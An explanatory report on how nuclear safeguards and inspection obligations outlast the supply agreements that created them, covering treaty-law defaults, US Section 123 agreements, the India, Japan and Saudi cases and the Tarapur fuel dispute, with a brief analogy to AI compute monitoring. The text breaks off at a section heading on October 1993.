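# How verification and safeguards obligations outlast the agreements that created them

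## What can outlast an agreement, and what does treaty law say by default?

Countries usually sell nuclear reactors and fuel under fixed-term agreements, and the reactors and fuel can outlast those agreements. A reactor supplied under a 30-year agreement may still be running in year 31, with supplied fuel in its core and storage pond. The spent fuel contains plutonium produced after the two governments signed. The buyer promised to use all of this only for peaceful purposes and to let inspectors check. Whether those promises still hold depends on what the governments wrote about the end of the agreement or, if they wrote nothing, on the general law of treaties.

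A survival clause is a provision that keeps named obligations in force after the rest of an agreement has ended. Most of the practice comes from nuclear trade, but the problem is general. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses agreements that would put a ceiling on the computing power used to train an AI system. In such an agreement, the counterpart of nuclear inspection would be compute monitoring, which means checking where AI chips are and what work they do, through records, inspection or hardware features. The chips would still be running after the agreement ended, like a reactor after a nuclear agreement ends, so the drafters would have to decide whether the monitoring should end too.

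### How agreements end

An agreement can stop operating in four ways. Expiry is the end of a fixed term, such as the thirty years in the example. In a termination, one or more parties end the agreement by joint consent, under a clause that permits it, or in response to the other side's serious breach. In a withdrawal, one party leaves an agreement that continues for the others. In a suspension, performance pauses and may later resume.

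Whether a state's exit from a treaty is a withdrawal or a termination depends on the number of parties. The law professor Daniel Joyner considers two exits in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*. North Korea left the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) in 2003, and the treaty continued without it. Some lawyers dispute that the exit took legal effect, though Joyner thinks it did. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on missile defences, in 2002. That treaty also provided for withdrawal, but the US exit terminated it because it had only two parties.

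Both treaties required notice, three months for the NPT and six for the missile treaty. The agreement stays in force during the notice period, and so do any inspections under it. This may be the last time that inspectors' right of entry is beyond dispute. The United Nations International Law Commission, the body of jurists that drafted the general rules on treaties in the 1960s, saw notice partly as time for the other parties to adjust. Its draft let a state revoke its notice any time before the exit took effect.

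Suspending a treaty preserves more of it than terminating it does. The parties need not perform the treaty during the suspension, but the legal relations between them remain, and they must refrain from acts that would obstruct its resumption. A buyer that destroyed its fuel records while inspections were suspended would have difficulty reconciling that with this rule.

### What may survive

An agreement can end some obligations and keep others, and in the reactor case five of them matter. The promise of peaceful use bars the buyer from using the reactor, the fuel or the plutonium for weapons. This plutonium is derived material, meaning nuclear material that a state produces with supplied fuel or equipment and that therefore carries the same obligations. The right to inspect belongs to the supplier or an international body. The duty to report requires the buyer to keep accounts of its material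 and send them in; without them, an inspector has little to compare with what is in the pond. After a specified breach or termination, the right of return lets the supplier demand back what it supplied. Confidentiality binds the inspecting side, which by year 31 holds three decades of drawings, inventories and measurements from another country's plant.

These obligations are much less useful separately than together. If a promise of peaceful use outlasts the right to inspect, the supplier can no longer check that the buyer is keeping the promise. A right of return is also hard to enforce against a buyer that has stopped reporting where the material is.

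### The default in the Vienna Convention

When governments have not settled these matters themselves, the fallback is the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which entered into force on 27 January 1980 and has 119 parties. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, counts at least thirteen articles in it that set default rules on termination, denunciation (a state's formal renunciation of a treaty) and withdrawal.

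Article 54 lets a party leave a treaty as its provisions allow, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no exit provision, Article 56 bars a party from leaving unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. The party must then give at least twelve months' notice. Under Article 44, a party that uses a right to leave must leave the whole treaty, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise. The buyer of the reactor therefore cannot keep its fuel deliveries and end the inspections. Article 60 allows a supplier that faces a material breach to suspend part of a bilateral treaty, so it could stop deliveries and keep the inspection articles in force.

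The joint-consent rule in Article 54 also limits what any survival clause can do. Two governments can agree to drop the clause, so it protects each of them only against a change of mind by the other.

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, unless the treaty provides or the parties agree otherwise, termination "releases the parties from any obligation further to perform the treaty" but does not affect any right, obligation or legal situation the parties created by carrying out the treaty before it ended. When a state withdraws from a multilateral treaty, the same rules apply between that state and each of the other parties from the date its withdrawal takes effect.

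A boundary is an example of a legal situation that needs no further performance, because once two states have fixed the line, neither has to do anything more for it to exist. In its dispute with Libya before the ICJ, the United Nations' court for disputes between states, Chad relied on a 1955 Treaty of Friendship between France and Libya that had a limited term. The court ruled in 1994 that the boundary stood whether or not the treaty was still in force.

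The right to inspect normally ends with the agreement that created it, unless the parties wrote a clause to keep it. Suppose an agreement ends after 30 years. Its end does not undo a fuel delivery made in year 10, and a buyer that diverted some of that fuel in year 12 is still answerable for the breach in year 31. But an inspection due in year 31 has not yet happened. For it to happen, the buyer would have to admit the inspectors, open its accounts and let them take measurements, and each of those acts would be further performance of a treaty that no longer requires any. Earlier inspections are completed acts and do not create a right to another one.

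Joyner reaches the same result for inspections under the NPT and adds that Article 70's protection of existing rights favours the recipient. A state that acquired technology and material as a member of the treaty keeps its rights to them when it leaves, and in his view no general rule of international law obliges it to return or dismantle them. In the reactor case, the buyer would therefore keep the reactor even though the inspectors would lose their access.

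Some lawyers disagree. Joyner quotes one who argues that inspection duties can survive because withdrawal does not absolve a state of obligations that accrued before it left. Joyner calls this a plain misstatement of Article 70. The argument has some force where an inspectorate had demanded a particular visit before the agreement ended and the state stalled, because the duty to admit that visit had already fallen due. It is much weaker for visits that nobody had yet requested.

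The drafting history also supports the narrower reading. In its commentary, the United Nations Commission gave examples of treaties that expressly provide for what follows their end. Its examples include a 1962 convention on the liability of operators of nuclear ships, which continues the operator's liability for a certain period after the convention terminates, for ships that a state licensed while it was in force. They also include the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state that leaves remains responsible for what it did as a member. The European provision does little more than restate Article 70. The nuclear ships provision is the closer parallel to a continuing inspection because it covers accidents that happen after the convention ends, and its drafters evidently thought they had to say so expressly.

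Other obligations in the reactor case fall between the delivered fuel and the future inspection. The table applies the wording of Article 70 to each of the five, assuming the agreement contains no survival clause. Several answers are open to argument.

| Obligation | Likely position in year 31 |
|---|---|
| Promise of peaceful use | Uncertain. Continuing restraint looks like further performance, but the supplier can reply that the buyer took the fuel on this condition, and that delivery created a lasting legal situation of which the condition is part. |
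| Right to inspect | Ends, except perhaps for a visit that the inspectors had already demanded. |
| Duty to report | Ends for new periods. The buyer arguably still owes any report that was overdue. |
| Right of return | Strong if the breach and the supplier's demand both came before the end, doubtful otherwise. If the agreement makes termination itself the trigger, that provision is already a kind of survival clause. |
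| Confidentiality | Uncertain, for the same reason as the promise of peaceful use, though here the buyer is the one that wants the obligation to continue. |

The Commission knowingly left gaps. Lawyers disagreed about the legal basis for rights surviving the treaty that created them, and the Commission declined to take a position. Some governments, commenting on treaties that become impossible to perform, had also asked about a fair adjustment where only one side had carried out its part. A supplier that has delivered everything and expected decades of peaceful use in exchange is in a similar position. The Commission did not disagree with the idea of an adjustment, but it thought the cases varied too much for a general rule and left them to good faith, so a government that wants something firmer has to negotiate it.

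The Vienna Convention does not formally govern many of the agreements in question. Under Article 4, it applies only to treaties that states concluded after it had entered into force for them, which excludes the NPT and the early supply agreements. The United States, a major supplier, has signed the Convention but never ratified it. The Convention also does not cover agreements with international organizations, for which states drew up a companion text, the *1986 VCLTIO* (1986). These limits matter less in practice because Article 4 leaves room for rules that bind states independently of the Convention, and lawyers generally treat Article 70 as a statement of such a rule. Joyner, for example, applies it to the NPT.

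### Two agreements, two endings

Under Article 43, when a treaty ends, a state remains bound by any duty it has independently of that treaty. For the buyer of a reactor, the other source of duties is usually an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957 and based in Vienna. The IAEA applies most nuclear safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that check whether nuclear material and equipment stay in peaceful use. Its methods include material accounts, seals, surveillance and environmental sampling. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019) describes them at textbook length.

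Safeguards are older than the IAEA's own inspections. Exporting governments began writing them into supply agreements in the early 1950s and at first used their own officials as inspectors, according to an IAEA (1983) booklet on the history of safeguards. The American agreements anticipated a later handover to the IAEA, and the transfers began in the early 1960s. In 1962 the IAEA made the first inspection under its own system, at a research reactor in Norway. That system covered only reactors with a thermal output of up to 100 megawatts. The IAEA replaced it in 1965 with one for reactors of all sizes, and by 1968 had extended the new system to plants that make fuel and to reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel.

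Safeguards agreements under the 1965 system are item-specific, meaning they cover only listed material, equipment or facilities and whatever the state produces with them. They are called INFCIRC/66-type agreements, after the IAEA circular that contains the principles. Their terms can vary because the circular leaves some matters open, such as the consequences of non-compliance and the settlement of disputes. Determining a state's obligations therefore requires reading its own agreement.

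A comprehensive safeguards agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. The NPT requires every member that is not a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition to have one. The model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, is in effect a complete text, and the IAEA's board approved its contents in 1970.

Both types of safeguards agreement are separate from supply agreements. In a supply agreement, two governments settle what one will deliver and what the other may do with it. In a safeguards agreement, a state and the IAEA, sometimes with the supplier as a third party, settle how the checking will work. Each agreement has its own duration and exit terms, so one can end while the other remains in force.

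If the supply agreement expires in year 30 and the buyer belongs to the NPT, IAEA inspectors still arrive in year 31, because the comprehensive agreement never depended on the supplier. Without a survival clause, however, the supplier risks losing its own rights, such as the right of return or the right to send substitute inspectors if the IAEA ever stops inspecting. If the buyer instead leaves the NPT in year 20, its comprehensive agreement lapses with its membership. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2015), a research institute in Washington, ranked this gap among the main loopholes still open. The supply agreement has ten years to run and the promise of peaceful use holds, but nobody checks it unless the supply agreement provides for other inspectors. A buyer that never joined the NPT may have only an item-specific agreement, in which case the length of that agreement determines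 how long inspections last.

Joyner firmly holds that a state leaving the NPT makes a clean break with the IAEA, but accepts an exception where a bilateral or regional agreement independently requires safeguards on particular material, or its return. Those obligations continue on the terms the parties set.

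## How do nuclear supply agreements keep safeguards in force after they end?

Joyner's exception, a bilateral agreement that independently requires safeguards, is standard in American nuclear trade because it is mandatory under US law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, American companies need a Section 123 agreement with the buyer's government before they can export reactors, critical reactor parts or reactor fuel. The agreement permits trade but doesn't guarantee it, and each export still needs its own licence. Congress tightened the Act in 1978, and Section 123a now lists nine requirements for these agreements, the first of which covers the period after the agreement ends.

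### What the Atomic Energy Act requires

The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* requires the buying country to guarantee that safeguards will continue on the nuclear material and equipment it receives, and on any weapons-relevant material used in them or produced with them, "so long as the material or equipment remains under the jurisdiction or control" of that country. The guarantee applies "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", even if either side terminates or suspends the agreement for any reason.

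The duty to keep safeguards has no fixed end date, but it ends for each item when that item leaves the buyer's jurisdiction and control. Most summaries shorten this to "in perpetuity". *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer from the US Congressional Research Service, uses the phrase, as does the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that campaigns against proliferation. If the buyer ships its spent fuel abroad with American consent, it no longer owes safeguards on that fuel but still owes them on the reactor. Shipping the fuel abroad without consent would break a different promise on the list, so the buyer cannot lawfully escape safeguards that way.

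The guarantee applies as long as the government has either jurisdiction or control over the reactor. If a foreign army occupies the site, the guarantee still stands because the government keeps jurisdiction even though it has lost control.

The wording on termination "for any reason" favours the supplier. Under the Vienna Convention's rule on material breach, a buyer whose supplier wrongly stopped deliveries might suspend its own obligations. Under Section 123a, the buyer must promise in advance that safeguards would continue even then. India and the United States had a long dispute over the reactors at Tarapur about a buyer's obligations in that situation.

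The guarantee covers safeguards "as set forth in the agreement for cooperation", so the negotiators of each agreement decide what kind of inspection will survive. A separate item on the list requires IAEA safeguards on all the peaceful nuclear activities of a buyer that has no nuclear weapons, but only as a condition of continued American supply. Once the supply agreement has expired, the Act requires safeguards on the American reactor, the American fuel and what came out of them, but not on a plant that the buyer built alone. If the buyer is an NPT member, its comprehensive safeguards agreement covers that plant for as long as the buyer stays in the treaty.

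The rest of the list includes promises not to use the supplies for explosives or any other military purpose, to guard the material, and to obtain American consent before reprocessing it, enriching it or passing it on. Congress did not specify that any of these promises must continue after the agreement ends. Read literally, the Act could let inspections continue after the promise they were meant to verify had expired. Drafters have avoided this by keeping more articles in force than the Act expressly requires.

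Dropping a survival clause by joint consent is harder under an American agreement than under the general law of treaties. The President may exempt an agreement from any of the nine requirements, but only after finding that the requirement would seriously damage American non-proliferation aims or otherwise jeopardize the common defence and security. An exempted agreement then takes effect only if Congress approves it by resolution, whereas an ordinary one takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it. An amendment removing the guarantee would presumably face the same test, so Congress could in effect block a change that both governments wanted.

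### The Indian and Japanese clauses

The US–India agreement entered into force in December 2008. Under its Article 16, six articles remain in force after the agreement ends. They cover reprocessing and enrichment, storage and retransfer, physical protection, peaceful use, IAEA safeguards, and the settlement of disputes. Article 16 also preserves one paragraph of a seventh article, in which India undertakes to place its civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards in perpetuity. India did so through a 2009 agreement with the IAEA.

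These articles remain in force as long as any item they cover is in the territory of the country concerned, or under its jurisdiction or control anywhere. For nuclear material, they also cease to apply once both governments agree that the material is no longer usable for any activity relevant to safeguards.

The list of provisions that survive termination omits two things that India and the United States bargained over. The first is the American assurances about fuel supply, including support for an Indian fuel reserve. These end as American commitments, although the adjacent paragraph on perpetual safeguards survives and mentions corrective measures India may take if foreign fuel stops arriving. The second is the right of return. Under the termination article, a government that wants its supplies back must give notice on or before the date the agreement ends. If India tested a weapon a year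 after that date, the United States could still insist on safeguards and peaceful use for what it had supplied, but it would have lost its contractual right to demand the items back.

In the 1987 agreement with Japan, by contrast, the survival clause covers the article on return as well as those on storage, retransfer, reprocessing, enrichment, physical protection, peaceful use and safeguards. All of them continue "to the extent applicable", with no end date. The United States could therefore still demand its material back ten years after terminating the agreement if Japan then ended its safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

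In both agreements, the promise of peaceful use and the inspections remain in force together after the agreement ends, and the duty to report to the IAEA comes with the inspections.

### Material that did not exist when the governments signed

These clauses mostly cover derived material. A large light-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, produces about 200 kg of plutonium a year. If none of it leaves the country or is reprocessed, the stock after 30 years is about 6,000 kg. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out a state making a bomb, so this stock equals about 750 significant quantities.

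The figure is approximate. One plutonium isotope decays with a half-life of about 14 years, which would reduce the total by about 5 per cent. The plutonium is in 600 tonnes or more of intensely radioactive spent fuel, and the buyer would need a reprocessing plant to extract it. Even so, when the supply agreement expires, the buyer holds far more potential weapons material than at any earlier time, and none of it existed when the agreement was signed.

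The reactor also keeps producing plutonium after the agreement ends, another 6 tonnes if it runs for another 30 years. The guarantee in Section 123a covers material "used in or produced through the use of" supplied equipment, so it also covers this plutonium, even if the buyer has switched to Russian or French fuel. That fuel comes under the American guarantee when the buyer loads it into the American reactor.

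If the United States supplied only fuel and the reactor came from elsewhere, American consent rights may cover only part of the plutonium. The fuel in the core may have several origins, and nobody can tell which atom of plutonium came from which batch, so governments assign shares by accounting. An agreed minute to the Indian agreement applies American consent rights to a share of the plutonium equal to the American share of the nuclear material used to make it. If a third of the fuel is American, about 67 kg of the 200 kg of plutonium produced each year counts as American. Over 30 years this comes to 2 tonnes, or 250 significant quantities. If the buyer turns that plutonium into new fuel and irradiates it, the same rule makes a share of the new plutonium American, and so on for later generations.

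Countries' shares can overlap. For example, uranium mined in Australia and enriched in the United States carries obligations to both countries, and the buyer needs consent from both. Australia's safeguards office applies the rule of shares to Australian uranium, along with a rule for mixing. When Australian uranium can no longer be distinguished from other material in a plant, an equal quantity of the mixture counts as Australian. These rules work only if someone keeps records. If a buyer stopped keeping them after the agreement expired, the surviving rights would soon become impossible to apply.

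Obligations can also apply to plants that the supplier never delivered. The last of the nine requirements concerns sensitive nuclear technology, which means non-public information important for enriching uranium, reprocessing fuel or making heavy water. If a buyer uses such information from the United States to build a plant, the plant and the weapons-relevant material it produces are subject to all the other requirements, including the continuing safeguards. This information is much harder to trace than a fuel assembly because the buyer can copy it and nobody can take it back.

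### How the obligations on an item end

Under IAEA safeguards agreements, safeguards on nuclear material end when the IAEA determines that the state has consumed the material, has diluted it until it is no longer usable for any nuclear activity relevant to safeguards, or can no longer practicably recover it. They also end when the state transfers the material to another country under the agreed procedures. Plutonium that has fissioned in a reactor is consumed, for example, and traces of plutonium in glass blocks of reprocessing waste may count as irrecoverable.

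None of this helps much with a pond full of spent fuel. The main plutonium isotope has a half-life of about 24,000 years, too long to wait for it to decay. IAEA policy has been to keep safeguards on spent fuel even after it is buried in a repository, because the state could dig it up again. The realistic options for ending safeguards on ordinary spent fuel are to reprocess and reuse it, which consumes only part of the plutonium each time, or to ship it to another country.

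When nuclear material is shipped to another country, the obligation to safeguard it moves with it. In 1978 Japan asked for American approval to send spent fuel to the United Kingdom for reprocessing, which Kerr and Nikitin describe as the first test of the procedure Congress had just created. Similar approvals followed, and in 1988 the revised agreement gave Japan advance consent, for 30 years, to send fuel to Europe. The US Department of Energy approved the return of the separated plutonium by sea on the same basis. Japan's duty to keep the material under safeguards ended when the fuel left the country and resumed when the plutonium came back. The United States controlled both steps because each required its consent.

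### If the IAEA stops inspecting

A duty to keep safeguards in place after an agreement ends is of little use if no one inspects. The IAEA might stop inspecting because the buyer has left the NPT, because the buyer and the agency have quarrelled, or because a war has made access impossible. American agreements usually include a fallback clause that requires the two governments to make other arrangements promptly if the IAEA is not applying safeguards. Those arrangements must follow IAEA principles and give equivalent assurance. The supplier's own officials would probably do the inspecting, as they did in the 1950s.

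The agreement with Japan has a clause of this kind. Under the weaker Indian clause, if the IAEA decides that it can no longer apply safeguards, supplier and recipient "should consult and agree on appropriate verification measures". The clause sets no standard for those measures, and India could block them by not agreeing. But even the stronger version depends on cooperation, because it obliges the buyer to conclude a new arrangement when it has very likely just fallen out with the previous inspectors. A buyer that refused would be in breach, and the United States could say so, but American inspectors would still have no access to the buyer's facilities.

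The right of return is meant for that situation. Under Section 123a, the United States must be able to demand back what it supplied, and any weapons-relevant material produced with it, if the buyer detonates a nuclear explosive device or "terminates or abrogates" an agreement for IAEA safeguards. The second condition is narrower than violating a safeguards agreement, which is how the Arms Control Association describes it. A state that cheats while keeping its agreement formally in force does not meet the condition, but another section of the Act requires the United States to stop exporting to that state unless the President grants a waiver. The Act does not require a right of return in agreements with the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT.

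Negotiators can add grounds for demanding the return of supplied items. The 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates lets the United States end cooperation and demand everything back if the Emirates acquire enrichment or reprocessing facilities or otherwise carry out those activities in their territory. Expiry alone is not a ground for return under the Act, so a buyer that has complied with the agreement for 30 years can keep the reactor.

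The United States seems very unlikely to use its right of return in full. In the worked example, it would have to ask a government that had just tested a bomb or expelled inspectors for hundreds of tonnes of spent fuel and a reactor building. The Indian agreement requires the supplier to pay fair market value and removal costs, and it requires consultations that give weight to keeping reactors running. If the fuel did come to the United States, Congress would probably have to review the storage arrangements, since the Act has a special procedure for foreign spent fuel. The right is more credible for small quantities, such as fresh fuel or the highly enriched uranium in a research reactor. For a power reactor, it mainly gives the supplier a legal basis for calling the buyer's continued possession wrongful.

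### How long the agreements last

The survival clause takes effect only when an agreement ends, and many agreements are designed not to end. In September 2026, Kerr and Nikitin listed 26 agreements, 20 of which have a stated 30-year term. The table sorts them by what happens when the term runs out.

| At the end of the term | Partners, with the year in which the term ends |
|---|---|
| Renews automatically for five years at a time | Morocco (2021), Turkey (2023), Euratom (2026), Switzerland (2028), Canada (2030), South Korea (2035), Australia (2040), Vietnam (2044) |
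| Renews automatically for ten years at a time | India (2048) |
| Continues until one side terminates | Japan (2018) |
| Has no fixed term | Taiwan |
| Extends if the parties agree | Argentina (2027), Brazil (2029) |
| Parties discuss extension at least two years earlier | Philippines (2054), Singapore (2054) |
| No renewal terms | Kazakhstan (2029), Ukraine (2029), Indonesia (2031), United Arab Emirates (2039), Russia (2041), China (2045), Norway (2047), United Kingdom (2050), Mexico (2052), IAEA (2054), Thailand (2055) |

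Some of the dates are doubtful. Morocco's term is listed as 30 years, but its start and end dates are 40 years apart. The U.S. Department of Energy's *123 Agreements for Peaceful Cooperation* gives 2040 as the end date for South Korea's agreement, but that agreement entered into force in 2015 for 20 years, which supports 2035.

The initial terms of the agreements with Japan, Morocco, Turkey and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, have expired, but all four agreements remain in force. For these partners, the survival clause would take effect if one side ended the agreement. It is more likely to be needed for the eleven agreements without renewal terms, where the governments must negotiate a new agreement and put it through congressional review. If they finish late, there is a gap between agreements. Deliveries that require an agreement stop during the gap, but the reactor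 keeps running and inspections keep their legal basis. The first such gaps could occur with Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Indonesia between 2029 and 2031.

### The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia

The American and Saudi energy ministers signed a Section 123 nuclear supply agreement and a separate bilateral safeguards agreement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The supply agreement has a 30-year term, and President Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August.

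Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review such an agreement. Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that the count began only on 14 September and would end on 13 December. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Senators Merkley and Markey introduced one in the Senate on 15 October. The Senate had not yet voted on 4 December. ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) says the resolution is unlikely to stop the agreement, since both chambers would have to pass it and the President could veto it. After the review ends, the two governments must still exchange diplomatic letters to bring the agreement into force. Trump has said publicly that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states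 recognized Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

The Arms Control Association classes the Saudi agreement as non-exempt, which means that the President has not waived any of the nine requirements. The Act therefore requires at least that safeguards continue after the agreement ends on American-supplied material and equipment, and on derived material, while they remain under Saudi jurisdiction or control. The agreement's closing articles may preserve further obligations, as those in India's agreement do.

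The plan is for Westinghouse AP1000 reactors, which have a design life of 60 years. If the agreement took effect at the end of 2026 and the first reactor started in 2036, the agreement would expire in 2056 and the reactor could run until 2096. At 200 kg a year, the reactor would make about 4 tonnes of plutonium during the agreement and 8 tonnes afterwards, all of which the minimum guarantee is meant to cover.

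It is less clear how long the special inspections would last. Saudi Arabia has a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA but has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, including to places a state has not declared. The bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out, partly substitutes for the protocol. According to Reuters' *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, the agreement allows inspectors into any place on a "covered site" with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. It went to the IAEA's board in November, and cooperation cannot begin until the board approves it.

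The Act preserves the safeguards set out in the supply agreement, so this short-notice access will last past 2056 only if the supply agreement incorporates it or the safeguards agreement has its own lasting term. Access also depends on how a covered site is defined. The Arms Control Association describes the scope as places where US–Saudi cooperative activities happen. A site covered because of ongoing cooperation could drop off the list when the cooperation ends, while a site covered because it holds American items stays on the list as long as the items are there.

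Enrichment, the most disputed part of the deal, raises the same question. The agreement lets the two governments approve enrichment after a two-year joint study, up to 5 per cent at first and up to 20 per cent after another study. War on the Rocks' *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought* (2026) describes the 5 per cent limit as a real restraint, provided somebody verifies it. If a Saudi plant used sensitive American technology, safeguards on the plant and its product would have to continue after the agreement expired. The American guarantee would not cover a plant that Saudi Arabia built alone or with another supplier, except for any American uranium used there. The Wall Street Journal reported that Saudi Arabia could pursue such a plant after ten years if the study recommended against an American one. Only the comprehensive safeguards agreement would then be certain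 to apply to the plant, and that agreement depends on Saudi membership of the NPT.

### What other suppliers have agreed to ask for

Section 123a restricts only the agreements the US government may sign, so a buyer that dislikes American terms can look for another seller, such as France, Russia or South Korea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose 48 member governments coordinate their nuclear export rules, was meant partly to limit this.

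The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines ask members to transfer listed nuclear items only under IAEA safeguards whose duration follows the formula in GOV/1621, a 1973 document submitted to the IAEA's board. Under that formula, a safeguards agreement should last for a period related to the actual use of the supplied items. When the agreement ends, its rights and duties should continue to apply to supplied material, and to plutonium produced from it, until the IAEA has ended safeguards on them in the ordinary way. This puts a survival clause in the safeguards agreement, while Section 123a of the US Atomic Energy Act requires one in the supply agreement. A buyer whose agreements follow both models owes continuing inspections separately to the IAEA and to its supplier. In 2005 the members added that suppliers and buyers should work out fallback measures in case the IAEA can no longer do its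 job.

The guidelines are not legally binding. Members carry them out through their own export laws, and a member that departs from them faces complaints but no legal claim. Since 2011, the guidelines have required the Additional Protocol for exports of enrichment technology or, for the time being, a suitable alternative such as a regional inspection system approved by the IAEA's board. The United States pushed for this condition, but the Arms Control Association argues that the U.S.-Saudi agreement departs from it and says that the administration's published proliferation assessment does not address the effect of doing so.

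In Resolution 1887, adopted unanimously in September 2009, the United Nations Security Council addressed all exporters, including those outside the group. The resolution "urges" suppliers to require that safeguards continue on everything they have already provided, and on the material produced with it, if the buyer ends its IAEA safeguards agreement. It only "encourages" them to require a right of return that applies if the buyer ends or withdraws from that agreement, or if the IAEA's board finds the buyer in non-compliance. The non-compliance trigger goes further than the minimum in American law because it would cover a state that cheats without formally leaving its agreement.

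The resolution's verbs reflect how far governments were willing to go. UN members must carry out the Security Council's decisions, but "urges" and "encourages" normally introduce recommendations, and the Council did not invoke its enforcement powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. An exporter can therefore leave out continuing safeguards without breaching the resolution, and its customer is bound only by the agreements it has signed. An exporter that wants these safeguards can cite the resolution when a customer complains that only the United States asks for them.

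## What happened to inspections when the supplier left or the agreement expired?

IAEA inspectors' right to enter a plant comes from the buyer's separate safeguards agreement, not from a survival clause in the supply agreement. If the safeguards agreement ends first, the buyer may still be obliged to its supplier to accept inspections that no inspector has a mandate to carry out. This has mostly happened with buyers outside the NPT. The main cases are India and Pakistan, which had only item-specific agreements.

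### How item-specific agreements end

The IAEA's *The Agency's Safeguards System* (INFCIRC/66, 1968) sets out the principles for these agreements. The principles bind a state only when its safeguards agreement incorporates them. Paragraph 16 calls it "desirable" for agreements to continue safeguards on the plutonium and other fissile material that a state produces, and on anything it substitutes for that material. The paragraph cites a provision of the IAEA's Statute that lets the agency require continuing safeguards on such by-products. But because continuation was only "desirable", negotiators could omit it, and the paragraph does not mention the reactor or the original fuel.

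Paragraph 26 lists the ways nuclear material can leave safeguards. Most, such as consumption or dilution, depend on what has happened to the material, but the last lets safeguards lapse when the conditions in the agreement no longer apply, "by expiration of the agreement or otherwise".

The formula in GOV/1621, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group later adopted, keeps plutonium under inspection even after the reactor that made it has closed and the agreement has ended. But GOV/1621 dates from August 1973 and was guidance for new agreements. It did not change older ones, such as India's 1971 agreement for the Tarapur power station.

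### The Tarapur bargain

Tarapur, on the coast north of Mumbai, has two American boiling-water reactors with a combined output of about 380 megawatts. *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement Relating to the Bilateral Agreement* (IAEA, 1971) contains both the plant's 1963 supply agreement and its 1971 safeguards agreement.

Under the 1963 agreement, the United States would sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed, and India would fuel the station only with that uranium or plutonium made from it. India owned the fuel it bought, but could reprocess the spent fuel in an Indian plant only after the two governments jointly determined that safeguards could work there. The United States had the first option to buy any plutonium India did not need for its peaceful programme.

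India and the United States disagreed from the start about why the reactors were under safeguards, and they recorded the disagreement in Article VI. India said it accepted safeguards on the equipment only because the station would burn American fuel exclusively, so it saw the safeguards on the reactors as a consequence of those on the fuel. The United States did not share this view. The disagreement had no practical effect while American fuel kept arriving, but it gave India an argument for removing the reactors from safeguards if the fuel stopped.

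In Article VII, India guaranteed that the safeguards "shall be maintained" and that it would not use the supplied material or equipment for atomic weapons or any other military purpose. The article has no end date, but Article X gives the agreement a term of thirty years from its entry into force in October 1963. Whether the guarantee could outlast that term later became the central legal question.

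The IAEA took over the inspections in January 1971 under a trilateral agreement with India and the United States. The United States suspended its own inspection rights only for as long as the items remained subject to that agreement, which kept those rights available as a fallback. Any party could leave the trilateral agreement on six months' notice, and if India had done so in 1980, the American right to inspect would have revived. But Section 27 tied the 1971 agreement's duration to that of the 1963 agreement, so the IAEA's mandate and the American fallback would both expire in October 1993.

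### The dispute over American fuel

India tested a nuclear explosive in May 1974, using plutonium from a reactor not at Tarapur, and fuel for Tarapur began to arrive late. In April 1981, P. V. Narasimha Rao, India's external affairs minister, told the lower house of parliament that the delays began with changes in American procedures from 1975 (Lok Sabha, *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement*, 1981). The American law of 1978 made things much worse. For exports after September 1980, it required buyers such as India to open all their nuclear plants to inspection, including those that had received nothing from the United States.

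India refused. Rao argued that a later domestic law could not change an agreement that was already in force and had the status of a treaty. In June 1980 President Carter overruled his own nuclear regulator and approved two more shipments. According to a press report that an Indian member of parliament read out, Deputy Secretary of State Warren Christopher told Congress at the time that if it blocked the fuel, India would very likely consider itself free of its obligations and might reprocess the American fuel it already had. He evidently did not expect India to keep the guarantee in Article VII if the United States stopped supplying fuel.

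By April 1981 only one of the two shipments had arrived. At talks that month the American side suggested ending the agreement amicably. Rao told parliament that the spent fuel belonged to India and that its ownership was not open to discussion. He said that ending the agreement tomorrow would have the same consequences as letting it run its full course to 1993. On this view, American rights ended with the agreement, however and whenever it ended. One member found it strange that the United States would abandon the agreement and still claim inspections and a say over the spent fuel. Another urged the government to terminate the agreement quickly to escape every obligation.

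The Indian government did not terminate the agreement. Rao preferred to leave the United States as the party in breach, and India also had a practical reason to wait, because the station needed enriched uranium. France took over the deliveries in 1983 at American request, according to a 1993 press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education. With fuel arriving and inspections continuing, the two governments could put off their legal dispute until the agreement expired.

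### October 1993

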